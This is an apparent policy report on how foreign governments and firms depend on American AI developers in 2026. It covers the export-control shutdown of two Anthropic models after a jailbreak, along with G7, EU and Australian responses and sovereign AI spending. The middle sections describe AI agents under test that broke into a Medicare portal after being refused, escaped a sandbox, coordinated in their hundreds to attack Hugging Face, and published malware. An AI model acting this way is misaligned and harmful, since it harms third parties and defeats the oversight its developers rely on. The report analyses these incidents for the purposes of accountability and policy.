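Anthropic could not apply that rule because, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and the order took effect immediately. An online service can see a customer's payment card and approximate location, but neither proves whether an engineer in Ohio is French or American. Business customers also build models into their own software, so Anthropic may never deal directly with the person using them. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

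In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. The company thought one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, and Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with safeguards against political favouritism. The company wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a process might have protected Anthropic, but foreign customers would still have depended on a decision made in Washington.

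### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

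Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One covers exports that help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That provision is an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians and Danes, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

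It is less clear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. The law covers sending a technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable's users never receive its weights, which stay on the provider's servers. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

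As one response, the government could argue that access to a model may eventually give away much of what it can do, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

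Rozenshtein raises the other possible argument, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack tool. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law went that far.

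A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government's legal position is weak, but this gives foreign customers little reassurance, because the order took effect the evening it arrived and a court case takes much longer. Congress could also remove the legal doubt by passing the bill.

### How strong the security reason was

Administration officials argued that Anthropic had left a dangerous product on the market after a warning from a trusted partner. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for dismissing the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had never refused to fix anything.

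Anthropic describes the jailbreak as far less serious, saying the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If these results are right, the foreigners who were cut off could still get these capabilities from a Chinese supplier.

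Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read the Amazon report after receiving it from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Amazon would not discuss the report, and the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so foreign officials had no neutral account to rely on.

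Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. By Anthropic's account, researchers there had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the public cannot tell from this evidence what gap the government thought it had found.

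The order's form also fits the stated danger poorly. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Anthropic was already blocking users in countries that the US considers adversaries, so the order mainly extended the block to people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

The ban on foreigners also has a partial defence. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and turned to export controls when it did not. Export controls were quick to use but apply only to foreigners. The French council suspected that another motive was to stop Chinese developers, including those working in Silicon Valley, from distilling the models. A ban on all foreigners makes more sense for that purpose, but it was not the reason the government gave.

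The case against Anthropic is mainly that it was overconfident, although it had warned at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks. It trained a new filter in a little over two weeks that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so it could perhaps have offered a fix before the government acted. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The case against Washington is stronger because, even if the danger was real, the government cut off its allies without warning them or publishing its evidence.

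### A hospital that loses its model overnight

British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The practical harm was probably small, because the model had been available for only three days. The harm would be much greater for a hospital that had relied on such a model for a year.

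A hypothetical hospital in Leeds sends out 300 discharge letters a day. An AI model drafts each letter from the patient's notes, and a doctor spends 5 minutes checking it. Writing a letter from scratch takes 20 minutes. When the model becomes unavailable at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, British time, doctors have to spend 15 more minutes on each letter, or 75 more hours a day in total. Over 18 days, that comes to 1,350 hours.

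In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model. The switch itself may take minutes, but the hospital first has to find every program that uses the missing model, including software bought from other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, adds that a customer may need to check its data rules, contracts and testing procedures before it switches. If the hospital spends three days confirming that the older model does not leave out allergies or get doses wrong, the loss falls to 225 hours.

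The hospital could reduce the loss further by testing a substitute in advance, though it would be paying for tests it might never need. Which substitute would work depends on the scope of the order. Another Anthropic model was enough in June because the order named only two models. An order covering all of a company's models would require a different supplier, and one covering several American companies would require a foreign model or an open-weight model run on the hospital's own computers.

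Local hosting and access contracts, two common precautions, would not have helped. The French council points out that Washington can have an American service switched off even if it runs in a French data centre. The Decoder reports that some European researchers want to secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract might entitle the hospital to compensation, but it would not allow Anthropic to ignore a US government order.

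### Evian and Brussels

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment of foreign users. He thought the order was the start of an era in which Washington would use AI as a weapon against its allies.

President Emmanuel Macron of France was more measured, calling it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. But he also described the reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist", as quoted in Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day*. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could go off at any moment, and promised more money for France's own AI industry.

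Altman attended a working lunch with the leaders and asked them to create an "international forum" that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide expert analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Common standards might have made it easier to judge whether the Amazon report justified a recall. But the United States could still have issued the order unless it had agreed to be bound by the forum's findings, and it continued to oppose global governance of AI into the autumn.

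The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. This would have met the allies' immediate need, but Washington would presumably have decided who qualified.

None of the nine statements the leaders adopted was specifically about frontier AI, but the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its economic effects. In his closing remarks, published as *G7* (Macron, 2026), Macron described plans for a group of democracies to develop common standards and share information on security. Ministers were to continue the work in September.

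The European Commission also accepted part of the American argument. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns", but that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

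The Next Web (2026) reported that the Commission negotiated with the White House, not Anthropic, to get the models back. This was sensible because Anthropic could not have restored access by itself, but it meant that a European regulator with legal powers over the company had to ask another government whether Europeans could use the company's models.

Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his own country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Many politicians elsewhere in Europe drew a similar lesson and called for more spending on sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or data that a country can keep using without another state's consent. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that everyone had known about the dependence on American technology but had "never quite felt" it before.

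### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

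| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Restored, with wider access for US and foreign partners still under discussion with the government |

The shutdown was less discriminatory in practice than the text of the order, because Americans lost the models too. American organisations got Mythos back first, which made the difference in treatment clearer. When Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners.

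Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the US government by providing earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assigning staff to work with government testers, contributing computing power, and sharing its reports on misuse before publication. It made no comparable promises to other governments, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This was a success for American officials, but a foreign ministry choosing a model could reasonably see it as a warning.

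OpenAI adjusted too, letting the government approve the partners for its first preview of GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the June order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to defy the White House. An administration official said any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government.

At the July hearing, reported by S&P Global (2026), members of Congress from both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Kessler confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order and said it did not need their review. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

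## June to October 2026: American AI agents enter foreign systems

A week after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. Australia found out 83 days later, when OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. The known harm was small, but the case showed that an American developer's experiments could reach a foreign government's systems without anyone there noticing, and that no law required the developer to disclose it.

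### How an agent leaves a test

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers test agents on large numbers of tasks. Some need the internet, while others are supposed to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the outside.

Several tests of AI agents went wrong in 2026. In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to find information online, and the agent carried on after a website refused its requests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had broken out of a sandbox. According to Sibenco, Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems after the company gave them internet access by mistake. None of this required the agents to have a hostile aim. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent may treat a refusal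 as an obstacle to get around unless its training or the surrounding software prevents it.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by an agency called Services Australia. Researchers use its statistics portal to look up aggregate figures. In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Most of the dates below, up to 15 September, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents, and are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach took place, so the often-quoted figure of 84 days mixes US and Australian dates.

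- **19 June, 4 to 5 a.m.:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public files.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
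- **Early September:** Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, meets Sam Altman. The government receives formal notice of the breach about a week later.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** The agency's staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the weakness is real.
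- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York, where he is attending the UN General Assembly.
- **29 September:** OpenAI publishes an apology.
- **6 October:** At a parliamentary hearing on AI, OpenAI concedes that its conduct was "not good enough".
- **10 November:** The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies.

Albanese said on 10 November that there was a "clear indication" that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details. Outsiders cannot check this because the government has released the review's recommendations but not its findings, which he suggested was for national security reasons. But he is probably right. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal did not hold individual records.

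OpenAI told the agency more than it told the public. It said publicly that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In its email of 10 September, it told the agency that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The word "included" makes the public statement accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the agent had written anything to a government server.

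Ministers had their own reasons to play the incident down. Marles said the agent's contact with three other public bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from that institute. It obtained none in either account, but "entirely normal" understates what it tried to do.

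### Where the 83 days went

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. The first delay was mainly a failure of monitoring. Australian government systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email, and OpenAI could easily have sent a provisional warning in August.

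The warning mattered more than the stolen statistics because the portal was still vulnerable and anyone else could have found the weakness. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is even roughly right, 29 days was a very long time to leave the portal's owner uninformed.

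Albanese also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI had emailed a disclosure inbox, where security researchers normally report flaws in someone else's website. But it was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, and its chief executive, Altman, had just met the deputy prime minister. There is no public evidence that Altman knew of the breach when they met. According to Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents, Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email (*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

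The Australian government was slow too. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email. By then, officials were worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Albanese told the public about five days later.

### Hugging Face and the Anthropic tests

OpenAI discovered the Australian Medicare breach during a wider review that it began after a more serious attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it said so publicly the next day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one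 another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

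| Who was affected | Developer | Date of access | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Australia) | OpenAI | 19 June | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, and the government told the public on 24 September | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| Hugging Face (United States) | OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days, then 8, after the attack ended |
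| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest tests |

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, after Hugging Face had already gone public. In the Australian Medicare case, which nobody outside the company had noticed, OpenAI took at least 29 days to send a private email. The difference looks bad, but two cases cannot show that publicity caused it. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and was an emergency, while the Medicare breach was one finding in a review of an enormous number of old records.

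The Australian breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face was not a foreign government and, as far as is known, neither were the organisations in Anthropic's disclosure. The breach also showed how little Australia's security services could learn on their own. On 24 July, in a notice prompted by recent events, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warned that agents can create new risks if developers do not design and monitor them properly. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but the directorate did not learn of it until September.

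### Who had a duty to tell whom

Australia had laws on computer intrusion and cyber incident reporting, but they did not require a foreign AI developer to report what its agent had done. The Cyber Security Act 2024 came closest. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* explains that the act requires organisations that pay a ransom to hackers to report the payment within 72 hours. The text of the act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) also provides for voluntary sharing of information about significant incidents with the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The drafters were thinking of victims who might hide an attack, and had no reason to expect that a developer would discover its own agent's break-in two months later and have to decide whether to disclose it.

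The decision was therefore entirely up to OpenAI, according to the Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in Computertrends. OpenAI had no written rule of its own for making it, as it had told the Future of Life Institute in a survey. Its voluntary Seoul commitments set no deadline for warning another country about an incident.

Reporting duties elsewhere would not have helped Australia much. The EU code of practice asks signatories to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and under California's SB 53, reports go to a state agency. Reading aggregate statistics on an Australian server probably would not count as serious enough under either. Even if it did, the EU or California regulator would have had to tell the Australian government. The federal law that OpenAI requested in September might close the reporting gap in the United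 States, but it would help foreign victims only if it also required notice to them.

Britain was no better prepared. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator on 14 September, but a government update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian criminal law. Marles said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about this. Some news reports in November said flatly that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has decided the matter. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have reported one. Its decision not to may have been sensible, given the minor harm, but it left OpenAI's liability untested.

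### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada had already argued with OpenAI about when a company must warn a foreign authority. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Some employees had wanted to alert Canadian police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI said the account's activity had not shown a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police after the shooting, and the Canadian government summoned OpenAI representatives to explain.

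This was a harder decision than the one about Medicare. A prompt warning to Services Australia would not have invaded anyone's privacy, but a company that reports every violent conversation would give the police the private messages of many people who will never hurt anyone. Foreigners already have reason to worry about what American companies do with their data. Nobody can know whether a warning to the police in 2025 would have prevented the killings.

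In both cases, OpenAI set the threshold itself and applied it in private. Canadians could dispute its judgement only after people had died. A legal duty to report would still require judgement, but an elected parliament would decide how much risk justifies a report, and a court could review the result.

### What Australia proposes

The Medicare breach led Australia to reverse its AI policy in less than a year. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan had dropped proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws. The plan gave A$30 million to a new AI Safety Institute with no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

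On 10 November Albanese and three ministers announced mandatory rules for companies that build the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
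- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Several of the duties resemble promises American developers made in Seoul, but a company that breached the duties could be fined.

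Companies are not yet required to report immediately when a model misbehaves, although some news reports gave the impression that they are. The review asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not said how many hours or days companies would get, what would count as an incident, or which models the law would cover.

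The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Australia already restricts the purposes for which the government may use a victim's report of a ransom payment. The developer is often the only one who knows about an incident, and if reporting it leads straight to prosecution, the company has less reason to search its old records as thoroughly as OpenAI did. But a company that could avoid all liability by reporting promptly would have less reason to prevent incidents.

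Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when an engineer gave an agent a harmless task and the agent broke into a server. The new offence would depend mainly on the company's precautions instead. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because, in his view, the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

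Enforcement would be difficult even with a good statute. The rules would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so Australia's leverage comes mainly from access to its market. But an agent on a server in the United States can reach an Australian website whether or not its developer has customers in Australia. A regulator would also need staff who can judge an agent's behaviour from its logs. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them.

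Australia also wants investment from these companies. OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Washington has already criticised Australia's social media rules. However, the opposition welcomed the plan, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would support a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. A reporting duty therefore has a good chance of passing. The companies may not support the criminal offence, which the government proposed later.

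### Companies that report and companies that stay silent

The public knows about most of these incidents because the developers looked for them and reported what they found. OpenAI could have kept the Medicare breach secret, and Australia would probably never have learned of it. Nobody had accused Anthropic's models of breaking into the three organisations before the company disclosed the break-ins. These reports damaged both companies shortly before they planned to sell shares.

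OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After further incidents, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September. Foreign governments had no part in these decisions and could not have ordered them. But the pauses were expensive, which makes it harder to dismiss the companies' concern as public relations.

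The defence is limited because OpenAI began its wider review only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, and it withheld the Medicare finding from the affected government for a month. Its record is stronger evidence that it admits incidents than that it promptly tells the people affected.

Other developers' silence is not evidence that their agents behave better. A company may have reported no incidents because it contains its agents well, its agents are less capable, it has not searched its records, or it prefers to keep incidents private. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is correct. Australia did not detect the intrusion into its portal, so it could also have missed one by a Chinese or European agent. A government that switched suppliers because only American companies had admitted to such breaches might choose a developer that had never looked for them.

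## Mid-2026: surveys, spending and the search for alternatives

Officials, researchers and campaigners make most of the complaints about American AI developers. Surveys show that many other people abroad also lack confidence in the United States on AI, though far from everywhere. Governments have responded to their dependence on American suppliers by launching scores of national AI projects, but they and their companies still buy much of the technology from those suppliers.

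### What people abroad think

Between January and April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 more in the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had a lot or some trust in their own government, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. The table shows the shares for ten of the countries.

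| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
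| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

Distrust of the United States was strongest among some of its closest allies and neighbours. Nigerians trusted both the United States and China far more than their own government. Few Europeans who doubted the United States saw China as the better regulator.

Pew asked 13,696 adults in 12 other countries the same questions between February and May 2026. China came first this time, with a median of 43% trusting it to regulate AI, against 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). The 12 countries are mostly middle-income, and people in such countries tend to view China more favourably, so the result doesn't mean that people had switched from the United States to China in a year. The Philippines was the only one where people trusted the United States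 more than both China and the EU.

Interviewing for both surveys ended before the June 2026 directive, so neither can show how the cut-off affected opinion. A broader Pew study of 36 countries, reported in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026), found that ratings of the United States were falling and that fewer people called it a reliable partner.

Many people probably answered the AI question based on their general opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% on the left. Some people also knew little about AI when they answered. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, yet 89% trusted their own government to regulate it.

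Pew did not ask about the companies. Someone who distrusts the United States as a regulator may think Washington is too lenient with OpenAI, or may trust OpenAI and fear what President Trump could make it do. The surveys are good evidence that Europeans and Canadians have little confidence in American regulation of AI, but they don't measure whether people believe the developers' safety reports or would stop using their models.

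### What buyers do

European organisations spend about €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, and 83% of it goes to American providers, according to an April 2025 estimate cited in *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The estimate covers far more than AI, but AI developers sell many of their models through the same cloud providers.

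Price is one reason buyers stay with American providers. *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Karine Brunet of the French consultancy Capgemini, who told Reuters that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more. Some buyers will pay a much smaller premium.

A company that spends €1 million a year on American cloud services could pay €400,000 a year more at that rate. If it expects to lose access once in 20 years, it would pay €8 million extra for each interruption it avoided. Moving everything would make sense only if an interruption cost more than that, or if the company valued the added confidentiality. Moving just the tenth of its systems that it cannot work without would add €800,000 over the 20 years. A company can therefore take the risk seriously and still keep most of its systems with an American supplier.

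Lovable, a Swedish start-up worth $6.6 billion, lets people build websites and apps by chatting with AI, and sends their requests to models made by Anthropic and Google. On 4 June 2026, eight days before the June 2026 directive, Lovable announced a deal that it expected to increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold.

Other companies build products that can switch between models from several suppliers, and the German start-up Langdock sells software for this. Being able to switch protects these companies if one supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model. But a product that has to work with every model cannot take full advantage of any of them, and the protection is weak if all the suppliers answer to the same government.

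Governments also mix suppliers when they build national models. Most fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on local data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of such projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 25 that disclose which model they started from. Fourteen of these used Meta's Llama. Few projects used Chinese models before 2025, but Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now have projects built on Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan developed its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI.

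A government that builds on Llama already has the weights, so Washington can't switch the model off. But the government still depends on Meta for a better version, which Meta has no obligation to publish.

### How good the alternatives are

Buyers who want a model that no foreign company can withdraw have to run an open-weight model or train their own. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Heather West estimates that Chinese models are roughly half a year behind American ones. That gap hardly matters for many tasks, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

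A large model is also expensive to run, even when its weights are free. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so anyone running the model would need 20 of them to hold it, and more to serve many users at once.

Models that countries train from scratch are much further behind. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. South Korea's SK Telecom trained one of the largest, which has 519 billion parameters, on up to 1,536 H200s.

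A weaker model can still be the best choice for a particular job. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. The fine-tuned model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### What governments are building

CNAS counted one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments launched 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the surge began well before the June 2026 directive. Ten countries joined the list in 2026, including Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project.

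The count measures ambition better than independence, because CNAS includes any government-backed project with substantial public money and an explicit link to national strategic interests, even one that would stop working without an American supplier. Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. These totals combine money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

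Distrust of American companies is one motive among several. Chavez (2024) found in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that the most commonly stated aim was to protect national languages. Taiwan had a more specific reason to worry about culture, because when its national academy tested a Chinese-language model in 2023, the model gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day. There was already concern about losing access to foreign models, too. Australia's science agency warned that they might become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed", and the developers of Japan's Fugaku model wanted one that did not rely on foreign technology.

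The EU has the broadest plan. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with strategies for open-source software and for AI in energy. The package is meant to reduce structural dependencies and give European buyers more choice (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). One goal is to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years (Chandler, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, 2026).

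The largest sums are mostly targets for how much investment to attract, not budgets, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). They are an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training models. Open-source software gets €2 billion over seven years.

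Two weeks after presenting the package, Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best AI models safely. The Commission evidently wants to keep buying American models while becoming less vulnerable to losing them.

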